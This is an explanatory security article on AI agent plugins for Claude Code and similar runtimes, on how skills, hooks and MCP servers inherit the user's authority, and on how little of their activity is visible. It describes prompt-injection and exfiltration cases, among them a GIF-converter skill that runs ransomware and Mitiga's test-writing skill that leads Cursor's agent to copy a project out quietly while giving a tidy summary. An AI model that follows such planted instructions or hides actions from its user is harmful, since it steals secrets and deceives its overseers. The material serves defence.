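# Default trust and poor visibility in AI agent plugins: how credentials are stolen and what limits it

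## What agent plugins are and whose authority they use

An agent plugin is a third-party add-on that gives an AI agent new abilities. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading files or running commands, to finish a task. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the runtime, loads plugins, carries out the model's chosen actions on the computer and passes the results back. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and OpenClaw are all runtimes. People install plugins for much the same reason they install browser extensions. Someone else has already worked out how to fill in a PDF form or query a database, and reusing that work is quicker than repeating it.

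Many agents run on the user's computer under the user's account, and their plugins normally do too. Red Hat Developer (2026), the software company Red Hat's site for programmers, says in a guide to Claude Code plugins that this gives third-party code full access to the user's terminal, local files and environment variables, and that most developers install plugins without reading any of the source. Those files and variables include the user's credentials, the secrets that prove identity to a service: passwords, API keys (strings that identify a program to an online service), SSH keys (files that log their owner in to other machines) and session tokens. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) documents cases in which thieves used plugins to collect credentials.

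### Skills, hooks, MCP servers and bundles

A skill is a folder with a file of instructions, SKILL.md, and optionally scripts that the agent can run. The instructions are ordinary prose about how to do a job, for example which headings a report needs or which script to run and when.

A hook is a command that the runtime starts automatically when a set event occurs. As of late November 2026, Anthropic documents more than thirty such events for Claude Code, including the start of a session, the submission of a prompt and the end of each action the agent takes. The model does not control whether a command hook runs, so hooks are useful for tasks that should happen every time, such as checking a file's formatting after each edit.

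An MCP server is a separate program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for messages between agents and other software. It may run on the user's machine or a remote one. In the usual local setup, described in the Model Context Protocol specification, the runtime launches the server as a subprocess (a program started by another program), and the two exchange messages over the subprocess's input and output streams.

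A bundle packs several of these together so that one command installs them all. Anthropic uses the word "plugin" only for the bundle, but in wider use it also covers a skill or an MCP server that someone installs alone. Bundles usually come from a registry, a public catalogue where people find and install plugins. Anthropic calls its registries marketplaces, and each one lists plugins and where to fetch them. It runs an official marketplace and a community one, and anyone else can publish their own. Anthropic warns that an installed plugin can run code with the user's privileges, whatever its source.

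An invented bundle, report-maker, shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose that a consultant who writes a lot of client reports finds it in a registry and installs it for every project on her laptop. Three of its parts execute code:

- a skill with a script that turns notes into PDFs, which the agent runs when she asks for a report;
- a hook that runs after every file edit and marks the affected report as out of date;
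- a local MCP server that fetches report templates from the publisher's website.

She made one decision and installed three programs, each with its own trigger. The script may not run for weeks. The hook will run dozens of times on a day when she is editing a spreadsheet macro and not working on a report, because an enabled bundle in Claude Code is active in every session, even if nobody uses it. The server starts with each session for the same reason. Red Hat Developer points out that a skill can invoke a command, which can call a script, which can contact a server, and the user approved none of those steps separately.

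### How a skill loads

Most skills follow Agent Skills, a format that Anthropic introduced in 2025. It requires only the SKILL.md file, which opens with a short header giving the skill's name and description, followed by instructions in plain text. An earlier Red Hat Developer article lists three optional subfolders, one each for scripts, reference documents and static material such as images and templates.

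The agent loads skills in three stages, because a model can hold only a limited amount of text in view (its context window) and a user may have installed dozens of skills. Anthropic's engineers call this progressive disclosure, and *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains it with a skill for handling PDFs.

1. At startup the runtime places the name and description of every installed skill in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything.
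2. When the user's request appears to match a description, the agent opens that skill's SKILL.md and reads the whole of it into the context window.
3. If the instructions point to further files, the agent reads those it needs. The PDF skill keeps its advice on forms in a separate file, which the agent opens only when there is a form to fill in. The skill also includes a Python script that extracts the fields from a form, and the agent can run it without reading either the script or the PDF.

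The saving in the third stage also makes unsafe behavior harder to detect. Li and colleagues point out that the source code of a bundled script never enters the context window; the agent runs the script and receives only its output. With report-maker, the agent would see that a PDF had appeared. If the script had also copied a file from another folder, nothing in the agent's context would show it, however capable the model, unless someone had first told the agent to read the script.

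Once SKILL.md enters the context window in the second stage, its sentences act as instructions with much the same standing as the system prompt. Li and colleagues find nothing in the format that separates the skill author's instructions from data or marks them as untrusted. They add that models differ in how they resolve conflicts between a skill and its user. The skill's author also writes the description that the model uses to choose a skill, and so has some influence over when the instructions load. A skill with no scripts can therefore cause harm, because its text can direct the agent to use its existing ability to open files and send requests.

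### What a program inherits from its user

An operating system decides what a program may do mainly by the account it runs under. When a program tries to open a file, the system checks whether that account may open it, not who wrote the program or what the user wanted it for. A program that starts another normally passes it a copy of its environment variables, which are named values that developers often use to hold API keys. The new program can also reach the network as its user can. If the user has logged in to a service from the command line, the login is usually saved as a token in a file or password store for later programs to use.

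Claude Code's own installer is a harmless example of software using the user's authority. Some plugin registries are in private code repositories, which only authorised people can copy. According to Anthropic, when a user adds one, Claude Code copies it without prompting, using the credentials already on the machine for git, the standard tool for managing code. An SSH key works only if it needs no passphrase prompt. This is convenient for the user, but any other program under the same account that can use those credentials can also copy the repository without a prompt.

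All three parts of report-maker run with the user's authority. Command hooks run with Claude Code's environment and, according to Anthropic, can "modify, delete, or access any files your user account can access". Bundled scripts run with the user's full permissions, according to Red Hat Developer. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises runtimes to warn users that a local MCP server has the same privileges as the program that launched it.

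On a developer's machine those privileges open a fairly predictable set of places. Red Hat Developer's list of paths that a skill usually has no reason to touch is also a good map of where the secrets are:

| Place | What it commonly holds |
|---|---|
| `~/.aws` | Keys to the user's Amazon cloud account |
| `~/.ssh` | SSH keys for servers and code repositories |
| `.env` files in project folders | API keys and database passwords for the software under development |
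| `~/.config` | Settings and login tokens of command-line tools, among them GitHub's |
| Shell history | Past commands, including any that contained a password |
| Keychains | The operating system's own store of passwords and keys |

*Ambient authority* is the power a program has because it runs under the user's account, without anyone having granted it for the task. A plugin installed for one job can therefore also read unrelated files that the user can open, unless something else restricts it. People accept this risk when they know a program's author or publisher, but users of a registry often know neither.

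The opposite policy is *least privilege*, a principle that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, under which a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. In report-maker, the script needs to read the notes and write to one output folder, but it doesn't need the network. The hook needs to know which file changed and to record one mark. The server needs access to one web address and somewhere to keep templates. Nothing in the bundle needs `~/.ssh`. Red Hat Developer's earlier article applies the same principle to the whole agent, which should never have more permissions than its user and ideally only the subset needed for the task. The article leaves choosing that subset automatically to future work.

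A *confused deputy* is a program that has legitimate authority and uses it for somebody who has none. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, describing a compiler (a program that translates source code) that had permission to write in a directory where the system also kept its billing records. A user without that permission named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* applies the term to servers that act for several people. A tool request does not by itself tell an MCP server which user it came from, so a server with broad powers may use them for the wrong person. This matters less on a laptop with one user, where the main concern is that the agent may become the confused deputy.

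*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses both ideas to explain what a user grants by installing a skill. The skill gains no privileges beyond the session's, but it gains lasting authority to direct the agent without confirmation of each action. The agent already has the user's shell, files, network and credentials, and a skill that turns this access against the user makes the agent a confused deputy. A hostile plugin's code can therefore read secrets directly, through ambient authority, or its text can lead the agent to read them. A reviewer who inspects only the code misses the risk from the text.

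Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 skill listings from two registries in July and August 2026. They found evidence that half could run shell commands (typed instructions that control a computer directly), 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could reach credentials. They inferred these abilities by having a language model read each bundle, and they left out the most popular skills and the ones nobody uses, so the figures describe their sample and not the registries as a whole. The figures also don't measure intent. An honest deployment skill needs credentials to do its work, and a bug in an honest skill can expose them.

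A plugin uses the session's authority, so how much it has depends on the session. The same report-maker, installed under an account with no keys or logins, would have very little to steal, even if its author were malicious.

### From ChatGPT Plugins to Agent Skills

ChatGPT Plugins, an earlier extension system that OpenAI launched in 2023, kept third-party code off the user's machine. Each plugin had a manifest, a file that listed the operations it offered and the type of data each one accepted. The model used this list to compose a web request, and the provider's server did the work and returned an answer. Users switched plugins on for one conversation at a time, and Li and colleagues report that every plugin went through automated and human checks before it reached the store. A developer could run the server on a personal computer, for example with Wolfram's *ChatGPTPluginKit* package,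 but ChatGPT still reached it through requests to the listed operations. When OpenAI let ChatGPT run Python, it put the interpreter in what TechCrunch described as "a sandboxed, firewalled environment", which separated the running code from other systems and the network.

That confinement made the plugins less useful. Plugin authors had to know how to write a formal interface description, and the format could not express a procedure with several steps. Few developers or users adopted it. OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and closed the system on 9 April.

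Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 because, as *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains, every new data source required its own custom connection. Connecting five applications to twenty tools can take a hundred separate connectors, whereas with a shared protocol each application and each tool needs one implementation, twenty-five in all. MCP allowed code to run outside the provider's server. On launch day, Willison (2024) noted that the only way to try it was with the Claude desktop app and extra servers on one's own machine. His favourite of the thirteen example servers could read from and write to a database file on the user's disk. Remote servers followed, but local ones remain common. MCP also dropped compulsory review, since people typically install servers straight from a code repository.

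MCP kept typed operations, so the model can call only the tools a server offers, with the parameters it specifies. This restricts the model's requests to the server but not the server itself. A server running locally is an ordinary program that can open any file its user can. Even if report-maker's tool accepts only a template's name, its server could still read `~/.aws`.

Agent Skills, which Anthropic introduced on 16 October 2025, removed the typed interface as well. Anyone who can write clear instructions can write a skill, and a skill can describe a whole procedure with its exceptions and house rules, which neither earlier format handled well. Anthropic published the format as an open standard on 18 December. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, wrote that the specification could be read in a few minutes and was "quite heavily under-specified", and a day later he noted that OpenAI had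 added skills to Codex's documentation. Several dozen agent products now support the format. It is both broad and loose because skills are written in free prose, which can tell an agent to do anything it is able to do.

Li and colleagues grade the three mechanisms on what each design leaves open to an attacker. "Mitigated" means the design prevents the exposure, and "partial" means protection depends on the runtime behaving correctly. "Exposed" means nothing enforces a limit. "Critical" means the design makes matters worse, for example by making the exposure the default or hiding it from the user. A range of grades means that runtimes differ.

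| | ChatGPT Plugins | MCP | Agent Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of instructions from data | Mitigated | Partial | Critical |
| Binding declaration of what the plugin uses | Mitigated | Partial | Exposed |
| Breadth and duration of the user's approval | Mitigated | Exposed | Critical |
| Place where the code runs | Mitigated | Partial to exposed | Partial to exposed |
| Isolation while running | Mitigated | Partial to exposed | Partial to critical |
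| Review before publication | Mitigated | Exposed | Exposed |
| Expertise needed to publish | High | Medium | Low |

The grades are the researchers' judgements, and the last row is a scale of difficulty, but the direction is clear enough. The ranges matter to anyone choosing a setup. Li and colleagues report that the same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's hosted service but with full local privileges under Claude Code. Red Hat Developer says that nothing in a Claude Code plugin runs in a sandbox, which is true by default, though users can turn on filesystem and network isolation.

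Even a user who does so may not know what the skill needs, information that the ChatGPT manifest used to provide. A skill's author does not have to list these needs, so the user has nothing to compare the isolation settings against, and the user's approval at installation covers more than the description that prompted it, a mismatch known as the consent gap.

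## Working out what an installed plugin is allowed to do

Li and colleagues express the consent gap as a subtraction, which anyone can do for a plugin they are thinking of installing. A is the set of actions open to the agent: file operations, network calls and starting other programs. D is the set of actions that a skill declares in its description and the optional fields of its header. At installation the user approves D, plus whatever else they have read, but the skill receives all of A. The difference, A \ D, is everything the skill could have the agent do that its author did not mention.

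A skill might be described as tidying meeting notes, in which case D might contain only two actions, reading a note and writing one. If the agent that loads the skill can also open the user's SSH keys and send web requests, both of those actions belong to A \ D. The skill standard does not require authors to make D complete or runtimes to restrict the skill to D, so a narrow description is not evidence that the skill's access is narrow.

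Li and colleagues define A for the agent, so the notation needs adjusting to cover a whole bundle. A hook or a local MCP server is a separate program that works without the agent, and its granted scope is whatever the user's account can do. A also depends on which logins the account holds and whether the runtime approves commands automatically or asks first.

With those adjustments, the comparison takes five steps:

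1. List every part of the plugin that can run code or instruct the agent.
2. Write down what the author declares for each part.
3. Find out what starts each part, whether the user gets a prompt, and whose authority the part has.
4. Check how the runtime's current mode and settings change those answers.
5. Subtract the declared scope from the granted scope, looking at files, network, credentials and the agent's own settings in turn.

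The user then has to accept the plugin's remaining access or block it with permission rules or isolation. This assessment holds only until the plugin, the mode or the machine changes.

Claude Code helps somewhat with the first step. According to Anthropic, the details panel that opens before installation can list the commands, agents, skills, hooks and servers that a plugin adds. For plugins from a local or custom marketplace, it may show only a note that Claude Code will discover the components at installation. A plugin can also depend on other plugins. Claude Code installs and enables these along with it and lists them in the message afterwards, and they belong on the user's list too.

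### What one approval covers

Li and colleagues identify three properties of the approval that widen the gap. First, the approval persists, so a user who has installed a skill does not have to approve it again in the next session. In Claude Code, it can also extend across projects, because a bundle installed from the shell goes to "user scope" by default and is active in every project on the machine. Anthropic also offers a local scope, which enables the bundle in only one repository. Choosing it takes almost no effort and greatly reduces the number of sessions in which the gap exists.

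The approval also covers every action alike, from reading a template to deleting a folder, whether or not the user could undo the result. Runtimes that ask for permission while the agent works distinguish more between actions. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent starts with read-only permissions and asks before it edits a file or runs a command that can modify the system. A skill's instructions alone do not let a destructive command skip that prompt. But a user who lets the agent run a script has allowed everything the script does.

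Finally, the user's approval is tied to the skill's identity rather than its content, so an author, or a thief who has taken over the author's account, can rewrite the instructions later and keep the approval. The change can take effect quickly. Claude Code watches the folders that hold personal and project skills and picks up an edited SKILL.md within the running session. For skills synced from a claude.ai account, Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* describes a check about every ten minutes while the user is working, after which the new text loads without a restart.

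Bundles change more slowly. Automatic updating is on by default for most of Anthropic's official marketplaces and for those added from claude.ai, and off for the rest, including the community marketplace. After an update, Claude Code shows a notice with the plugin's name, and the next session loads the new version. The notice does not describe what changed or require a new approval. Still, Li and colleagues' claim that no mechanism notifies a user when installed content changes is too strong for bundles in Claude Code.

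### Why `allowed-tools` does not confine a skill

The header of SKILL.md may contain an `allowed-tools` field, which Agent Skills' *Specification* defines as a list of tools pre-approved to run, although the name suggests a limit. The field is experimental, and support for it may vary between runtimes. The only other place for an author to mention what a skill needs is `compatibility`, a free-text field of up to 500 characters where they might write that the skill requires git and internet access. Pandey and colleagues point out that an analyser cannot match such text against what a bundle does.

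In Claude Code, the agent may use a skill's pre-approved tools without asking during the turn that invokes the skill. This permission lapses when the user sends the next message. Every other tool remains available under the user's normal settings, so a skill that lists only a file-reading tool can still direct the agent to run a shell command. In Manual mode, the user sees the usual prompt for that command. If the skill lists the shell without restricting which commands it can run, that prompt no longer appears for the rest of the turn. The skill's author writes the list and so chooses which prompts to remove, though the user's own deny and ask rules still take precedence.

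Anthropic adds that this field takes effect even in a folder the user has never accepted as trusted, so a skill checked into a project can pre-approve its own tools there, including in an automated run. Anthropic advises reviewing the field in a repository's skills before running Claude Code in that repository.

The `allowed-tools` field matters most for commands embedded in the skill's text. Claude Code can run these while it loads the skill and replace each one with its output before the model reads anything. They never trigger a permission prompt. In Manual mode, a skill fails to load if it contains a command that nothing allows, but the skill's own `allowed-tools` can allow it, so the same author can write a command and approve it. The header can also register hooks, which start when the agent or the user invokes the skill and stay active for the rest of the session. A reviewer needs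 to read the whole header as well as the instructions.

Runtimes differ in what they do with the field. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, does not read `allowed-tools`, so a skill there gets whatever tools the host application provides. They treat the field in Claude Code as a restriction that the runtime enforces, but Anthropic's documentation is explicit that it restricts nothing. If researchers who study the format can mistake the field for a limit, ordinary users can too. Claude Code has a separate field, `disallowed-tools`, which removes tools until the user's next message. This helps against mistakes in a well-meant skill, but a malicious author can leave the field out.

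### How well declarations match what skills can do

Few skills declare anything beyond a description. In their scan of 6,309 skill listings, Pandey and colleagues found 6,061 with a readable header, of which 770, or 12.7%, listed any tools in `allowed-tools`. For the other seven in eight, D consists of prose. They then compared the 770 lists with what each bundle appeared able to do:

| Result for the 770 skills that list tools | Skills | Share |
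|---|---|---|
| Omits something the bundle can do | 457 | 59% |
| Lists something the bundle does not need | 304 | 39% |
| Matches | 166 | 22% |

The first two rows overlap because 157 skills make both errors. When an author omits a tool, the user is misinformed but still gets a prompt before the skill uses it. Listing too much removes prompts for tools the skill doesn't need. Authors most often omitted shell and network access, and most often over-listed file reading. The comparison also leaves out reading credentials and environment variables, the actions a user worried about theft would most want to see, because the field has no way to express them.

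The sample covers two registries, ClawHub and skillsmp. Skills on ClawHub declare tools more often (17.7% against 9.9% on skillsmp), but 88% of ClawHub's tool lists are incomplete, compared with 31% of skillsmp's. A tool list is therefore a poor sign that the author was careful.

By the same scan's rough count of granted abilities, half of the listings can run shell commands, 35% can read files and 31% can write them. Seven in ten have at least one ability that the researchers class as elevated. The separate shares probably understate what plugins can reach, since a shell can also read files and open connections. More relevant to theft, 397 listings, about 6%, can access both credentials and the network, which the researchers describe as a potential path for data to leave the machine. When they ran the skills in a sandbox, only 518 listings showed a shell command. A single session exercises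 only a few of a bundle's paths, so this count may miss some commands. The agent also used the shell in control runs, which makes the observed commands hard to attribute to the skills.

A clean result from a scanner that looks for bad intent does not show what a plugin can do. The scan classified 338 listings (5.4%) as malicious or suspicious. It also found 1,306 listings that it rated harmless but that had high or critical exposure, about four for every flagged listing at those exposure levels.

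The percentages are somewhat uncertain. Metano Labs, which employs three of the five researchers, builds and operates the scanner, and nobody outside the company has evaluated it. When the researchers re-scanned 89 listings, they got the same verdict 84% of the time. The low rate of declaration is more reliable because it comes from counting filled-in fields, not from a model's judgement.

### What starts each part, and with whose authority

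The `allowed-tools` field applies to skills. For hooks, servers and other helpers, permissions depend on how the runtime starts them. The table shows what Claude Code allows on the user's own machine, as Anthropic documented it in early December 2026.

| Part | What starts it | Prompt to the user | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script bundled with a skill | The agent, through a shell command | In Manual mode, yes, unless a permission rule or the skill's `allowed-tools` covers the command; in auto mode, a second model usually decides | User's account, inside the shell sandbox if the user has turned it on |
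| Command embedded in a skill's text | Claude Code, while loading the skill | None while the skill loads | User's account |
| Hook | Claude Code, when its event occurs | None for each run | User's account, outside the sandbox |
| Local MCP server | Claude Code, normally at the start of a session | At most once, when the server is new | User's account, outside the sandbox |
| Other helpers, such as plugin monitors and language servers (programs that analyse source code) | Claude Code, as it needs them | None for each run | User's account, outside the sandbox |

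A skill's script is the only part of a plugin that normally needs a permission decision each time it runs. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* recommends reviewing and testing command hooks before adding them. A prompt about a call to a server's tool covers only the agent's request, not what the server does on its own.

If the user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, it covers the shell commands that Claude runs and the processes those commands start, according to Anthropic. Hooks, local MCP servers, monitors and language servers still run with full access. The sandbox alone therefore restricts a skill's scripts but not the rest of the plugin.

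A plugin can also run code in two less common ways. It may register JavaScript functions that Claude Code calls inside its own process. Anthropic calls this a mod. Some plugins install by running a command that their marketplace specifies. Claude Code shows the user that command and asks them to accept it, so this is a rare case in which the user is prompted before any third-party code runs.

### How the runtime's defaults change the answer

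Claude Code has several permission modes, and the one a session starts in depends on the user's plan, settings and where they start it, so users need to check the mode before relying on a prompt. In Manual mode, Anthropic says, the agent's file-reading tools ask before opening anything outside the project folder. In auto mode they don't ask, and a separate model called a classifier reviews riskier actions for safety in the user's place. If a skill's text directs the agent to a private file outside the project, the user may therefore see one prompt in Manual mode and none in auto mode. Even in Manual mode, Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only shell commands without asking, and those have wider read access than the file tools.

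Claude Code checks project content less strictly in automated runs. Scripts call it in non-interactive mode, where nobody is present to answer questions. In this mode, it skips the dialog that asks whether to trust a folder and treats the folder as trusted. Anthropic states that hooks committed to a repository's settings file run in this mode even if the user has never trusted the folder. The trust check for new MCP servers is also off. The same repository may therefore face much looser checks in a nightly job than when a developer works in it interactively.

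The hosted version of Claude Code runs each session in its own virtual machine in Anthropic's cloud, with limited network access by default. The machine holds a restricted credential, and a proxy outside the machine translates it into the user's real GitHub token. A plugin that read every file there would find the project's code and anything the user had put in it, but not the SSH keys on their laptop. Plugins enabled only in the user's local settings do not load in these sessions, while skills enabled on their claude.ai account do.

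Two arrangements look like the hosted service but lack its protection. Remote Control shows a session in the browser, but all the code runs on the user's own machine. When an organisation routes cloud sessions to its own servers, it becomes responsible for isolation and network limits.

None of these defaults carries over to Codex or OpenClaw. The skill standard leaves approval, isolation and the effect of `allowed-tools` to each product. Someone who runs the same skill in either product needs to check that product's current documentation for which permission mode it starts in, which parts of a plugin run without a prompt, which processes its sandbox, if any, covers by default, and how it handles configuration files in an untrusted folder. Until they have those answers, it is safer to assume that every part of the plugin has the full authority of the account.

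### The comparison for report-maker

Suppose report-maker's description is "Turns notes into formatted client reports" and its header pre-approves the bundled PDF script. The consultant installed the bundle for all her projects on a laptop that also holds SSH keys and a cloud login. She works in Manual mode with the sandbox off.

| Part | Declared scope | Start and prompt | Reach beyond the declaration |
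|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in SKILL.md | Making a report from notes | The agent reads them when a request matches; it still asks before edits and most commands | Any use of the agent's tools, including reading another client's files |
| PDF script | Turning notes into PDFs | The agent runs it; no prompt, because the header pre-approves it | Every file she can open, any network address, any program she can start |
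| Edit hook | Nothing | Claude Code runs it after every file edit; no prompt | The same, in every project |
| Template server | Nothing explicit; formatted reports imply templates | Claude Code starts it with the session; at most one prompt | The same, for the length of the session |

A single sentence describes three programs, each of which can read her cloud keys and send them anywhere. The hook is worth checking first because it declares nothing, runs more often than the others, and runs without asking for her approval.

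Small changes to the setup affect only some of the rows. If she deleted the pre-approval from the header, she would see a prompt before the script ran, but it would show the command and not the files the script then opens. If she turned on the shell sandbox, the script could reach less, but the hook and server could reach as much as before. Installing the bundle for a single repository would keep all four parts out of her other projects but would not limit what they could reach while she worked in that one.

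The subtraction should include the agent's own settings. Li and colleagues note that agents read files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md at startup as standing instructions, and that a skill able to write files can change them. Any of report-maker's three programs could do the same. The change would affect sessions in which nobody used report-maker and remain after she uninstalled the bundle.

### Cases in which the gap mattered

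In December 2025, Cato CTRL, the threat-research team at the security company Cato Networks, demonstrated the problem by building a skill that presented itself as a GIF converter. According to Li and colleagues, the skill's script downloaded and ran MedusaLocker, ransomware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, and returned harmless-looking output to the agent. In the notation above, D was converting images, and the download and encryption fell in A \ D. One approval of the skill covered all of it, with no further prompts.

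This was a researchers' demonstration, so it shows that the method works, but not how often criminals use it. The outcome depended on where the code ran. Li and colleagues observe that a script confined by file and network isolation can reach far less than one running with the user's privileges. The approval given to the skill would have been equally broad in either case.

The security company Check Point's research team found two flaws in Claude Code that opened a similar gap without any plugin. Both involved project configuration, the settings files that a repository can include to set up an agent for everyone who works on it. CVE-2025-59536 let a malicious repository define hooks that ran shell commands as Claude Code started, before it asked the user whether to trust the folder. CVE-2026-21852 let a project setting redirect Claude Code's traffic, including the user's authentication token,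 to an attacker's server. Anthropic has patched both.

A person who opens a folder to look at some code usually believes they have approved nothing, so the declared scope in these cases was close to empty. In interactive sessions, Claude Code now holds back the hooks in every settings file until the user accepts the folder. Non-interactive mode still runs a repository's hooks without that acceptance, by design. For unfamiliar repositories, Anthropic recommends reviewing the settings files first or turning hooks off for the run. This matters for plugins because settings are stored in ordinary files, so a plugin that can write to a project can also change its settings.

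### Consent, and the comparison with ordinary software

Someone might argue that the user agreed to all this, since there is an install panel, Anthropic tells people to read it because a plugin can run hooks and servers, and the source files are usually available. This is a good argument for a user who has read every file in the version they run. They approved the code as well as the description, so little remains in A \ D except behaviour they failed to foresee.

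Few installations are like that. The panel lists the kinds of component in a bundle but not the files or addresses they can reach, and for some marketplaces it lists no components at all. Installing from the shell skips the panel, and one form of the command adds a new marketplace without a confirmation step. When an organisation turns on a plugin for its members, the plugin syncs to their machines without any decision by them. Users also cannot consent to risks to other people's property. The consultant may accept a risk to her own files, but not to the keys to a client's cloud account.

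A stronger objection is that plugins are like ordinary software packages. A package from npm or PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python code, also runs under the user's account and can open the same folders. Kapner (2026), in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, lists the absence of central vetting and code signing, and says that a user must trust the developer's whole release pipeline. Much of that also applies to packages. The objection is correct for report-maker's template server, which is an ordinary program.

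Li and colleagues also compare the skill marketplaces to npm and PyPI in their early years, but argue that a compromised skill is worse because it acts in the user's own environment rather than inside a single application. The difference is smaller than they suggest, since a package that a developer runs on a laptop also acts in the user's own environment.

A better reason to treat skills differently from packages is that a skill's prose, unlike a package's documentation, affects what the agent does, so the usual code review for packages covers only part of a skill. A skill's header also lets its author turn off prompts that the runtime would otherwise show.

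The comparison also depends on the type of software. Phone apps and browser extensions run on platforms that enforce a list of permissions. Pandey and colleagues note that developers there tend to request more permissions than they need, because an app cannot use one it did not request. Among skills that declare tools, listing too few is the more common error, and the skill still works because the runtime does not restrict it to the tools on its list.

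Even where an unknown plugin is only as risky as an unknown package, anyone who would hesitate to run the package on the machine that holds their cloud keys should also hesitate to install the plugin, and should read the plugin's instructions as carefully as its code.

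## Finding out what a plugin does after installation

Subtracting a plugin's declared scope from its granted scope gives the most it could do on a particular machine. Finding out what it has done requires a record of its activity, and nobody has a complete one on a default installation. The model, the user, the runtime's log and the user's employer each lack different information, so a better record for one may not help the others.

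### Who misses what

The model does not see what happens inside a program the agent starts. Asking the agent afterwards what report-maker did is a weak check, because the agent can only repeat what the bundled script printed. Hooks are even less visible. As of late November 2026, according to Anthropic, the plain output of a successful hook on a file edit goes to a debug log, where neither the model nor the user sees it. Commands embedded in a skill's text run before the model reads the skill, so, as Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) points out, the model's defences against malicious instructions cannot stop them.

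The user sees the request, the finished task and some permission prompts, which show commands but not the files those commands open. Claude Code also hides the completion notices of background hooks by default, and a malicious skill can include instructions for the agent to leave a step out of its summary.

The runtime's log leaves out actions that don't pass through the runtime. When the agent uses Claude Code's own file-reading tool, Claude Code handles the request and can record the path. When the agent runs a script, Claude Code starts the process and waits for it to finish, but the script's requests to open files or connect to a server go straight to the operating system. The log may therefore include a permitted command, its duration and whether it succeeded, but not the files that the command's child processes read. The same applies to hooks and local MCP servers, so the log records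 least about the third-party code that most needs monitoring.

An employer may not know which plugins its staff have. Copying a skill's folder into a home directory doesn't require an administrator's approval, and a skill can also arrive inside a code repository downloaded for other reasons. A company's list of approved software might include Claude Code but none of the plugins staff have added to it. Not knowing becomes urgent when a registry takes down a malicious skill because, as Li and colleagues note, the skill format has no way to extend the removal to copies already on people's machines.

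### The Mitiga demonstration

Mitiga Labs' *007*, which Li and colleagues date to February 2026, describes an experiment in which researchers at the security company Mitiga copied out a whole software project. They wrote a skill that offered to help with software tests and loaded it into Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The skill produced good-looking tests, but it also instructed the agent to work quietly and to treat copying the project to a public repository the researchers controlled as part of the job.

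Cursor did not fully follow the first version of the instructions. The researchers asked it to make them quieter, and it did, also writing a list of commands to pre-approve. In the final version, the user had to respond only four times. The agent gave a tidy summary of the tests, but the entire project was in the outside repository. Cursor's `skill-audit.log` file was empty after two runs.

Li and colleagues report that Mitiga published this skill on skills.sh, a large public catalogue, and inflated its popularity. Mitiga's own account describes that part as what an attacker would do. This was one skill in one editor, so it shows that the method works but not how common it is. Mitiga Labs' *PromptLogger* later described six real cases in public repositories of instruction files that send out prompts and tokens, often with an empty audit log.

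The empty log is weaker evidence than it seems, because Mitiga does not explain what Cursor is supposed to write there, and the copying left evidence elsewhere, including a pull request (a proposal to add code to a repository) that Cursor's agent had signed. But anyone who relied on that log alone would have concluded that nothing had happened.

A fuller log might not have helped much. Even if it had listed every command, the theft would have appeared as an upload of code to GitHub, which is an everyday action for a developer's agent. Mitiga similarly complains that agents now write so much code that tracking them produces a lot of noise. Li and colleagues conclude more generally that logging an agent's actions is insufficient when the agent did what it was asked and the harm lies in what it read and where it sent it. To spot the theft, a reviewer needs a description of normal behaviour for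 that skill. For example, a skill for writing tests should read the project, write test files and run them, but has no reason to send the project to a stranger's repository.

The skill format does not require authors to supply such a description, so the user has to write one. For report-maker, three lines are enough, one for each program, listing the least it needs to do its job. Anything else in a record is worth checking. This works less well for a plugin with a broad job, such as researching topics on the web, because almost any address could be legitimate. Li and colleagues expect monitoring of such skills to raise false alarms.

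### Listing what is installed

The easiest step is to list what is installed. In Claude Code, the `/plugin` panel shows installed bundles, `/mcp` shows the MCP servers and `/permissions` shows the permission rules. The `/hooks` menu labels each hook with its origin, such as a plugin or a settings file, and selecting a hook shows the full text of what it runs. Hooks from a skill's header appear only after the skill has been used, so checking the menu again later in the session can reveal more. Skills installed by hand are in folders such as `~/.claude/skills`, in individual repositories, and in `~/.agents/skills`, a shared folder that several agents can read.

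An organisation can automate this. StepSecurity, a security company, sells a scanner that searches these locations on every developer's machine. It flags skills that include script files, register hooks or run shell commands while loading. It also computes a hash, a short value based on a file's content, for each SKILL.md file and compares the hashes across machines. Different hashes mean that some people have a different copy, but they don't show which copy is the right one. The scanner also displays how often Claude Code has recorded each skill's use. StepSecurity warns that a blank means no record is available, not zero uses.

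An inventory lists the things that could act, but not what they did. It also goes out of date with the next installation. Keeping it current takes one person a few minutes every so often. A company needs another program on every machine and a list of who has installed what, which is a mild intrusion compared with the methods below.

### Exporting the runtime's telemetry

Claude Code can send a stream of events to a monitoring system through OpenTelemetry, a common format for such data. According to Anthropic, as of October 2026 this export is off until someone configures it. When it is on, it leaves out most names and commands unless a second setting adds the details of each tool call.

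| Activity | With export on | With tool details on as well |
|---|---|---|
| A third-party plugin loads | A coded identifier, whether the plugin has hooks or MCP servers, and how it came to be enabled | Its name and, where declared, its version |
| A hook runs | The triggering event, how many hooks matched and succeeded, and the total time | No more, unless separate beta tracing is on |
| The agent runs a shell command | Success, duration, and whether a person or a setting approved it | The full command |
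| The agent calls an MCP server's tool | The same | The server, the tool and the arguments |
| A script, hook or server opens a file or connection | Nothing | Nothing |

Telemetry is a good inventory of enabled plugins because Claude Code sends the event in the first row for each one at the start of every session. The last row is the blind spot described above, and no setting in this export removes it. Claude Code also does not pass its telemetry settings to the programs it starts, so a hook or server does not begin reporting automatically.

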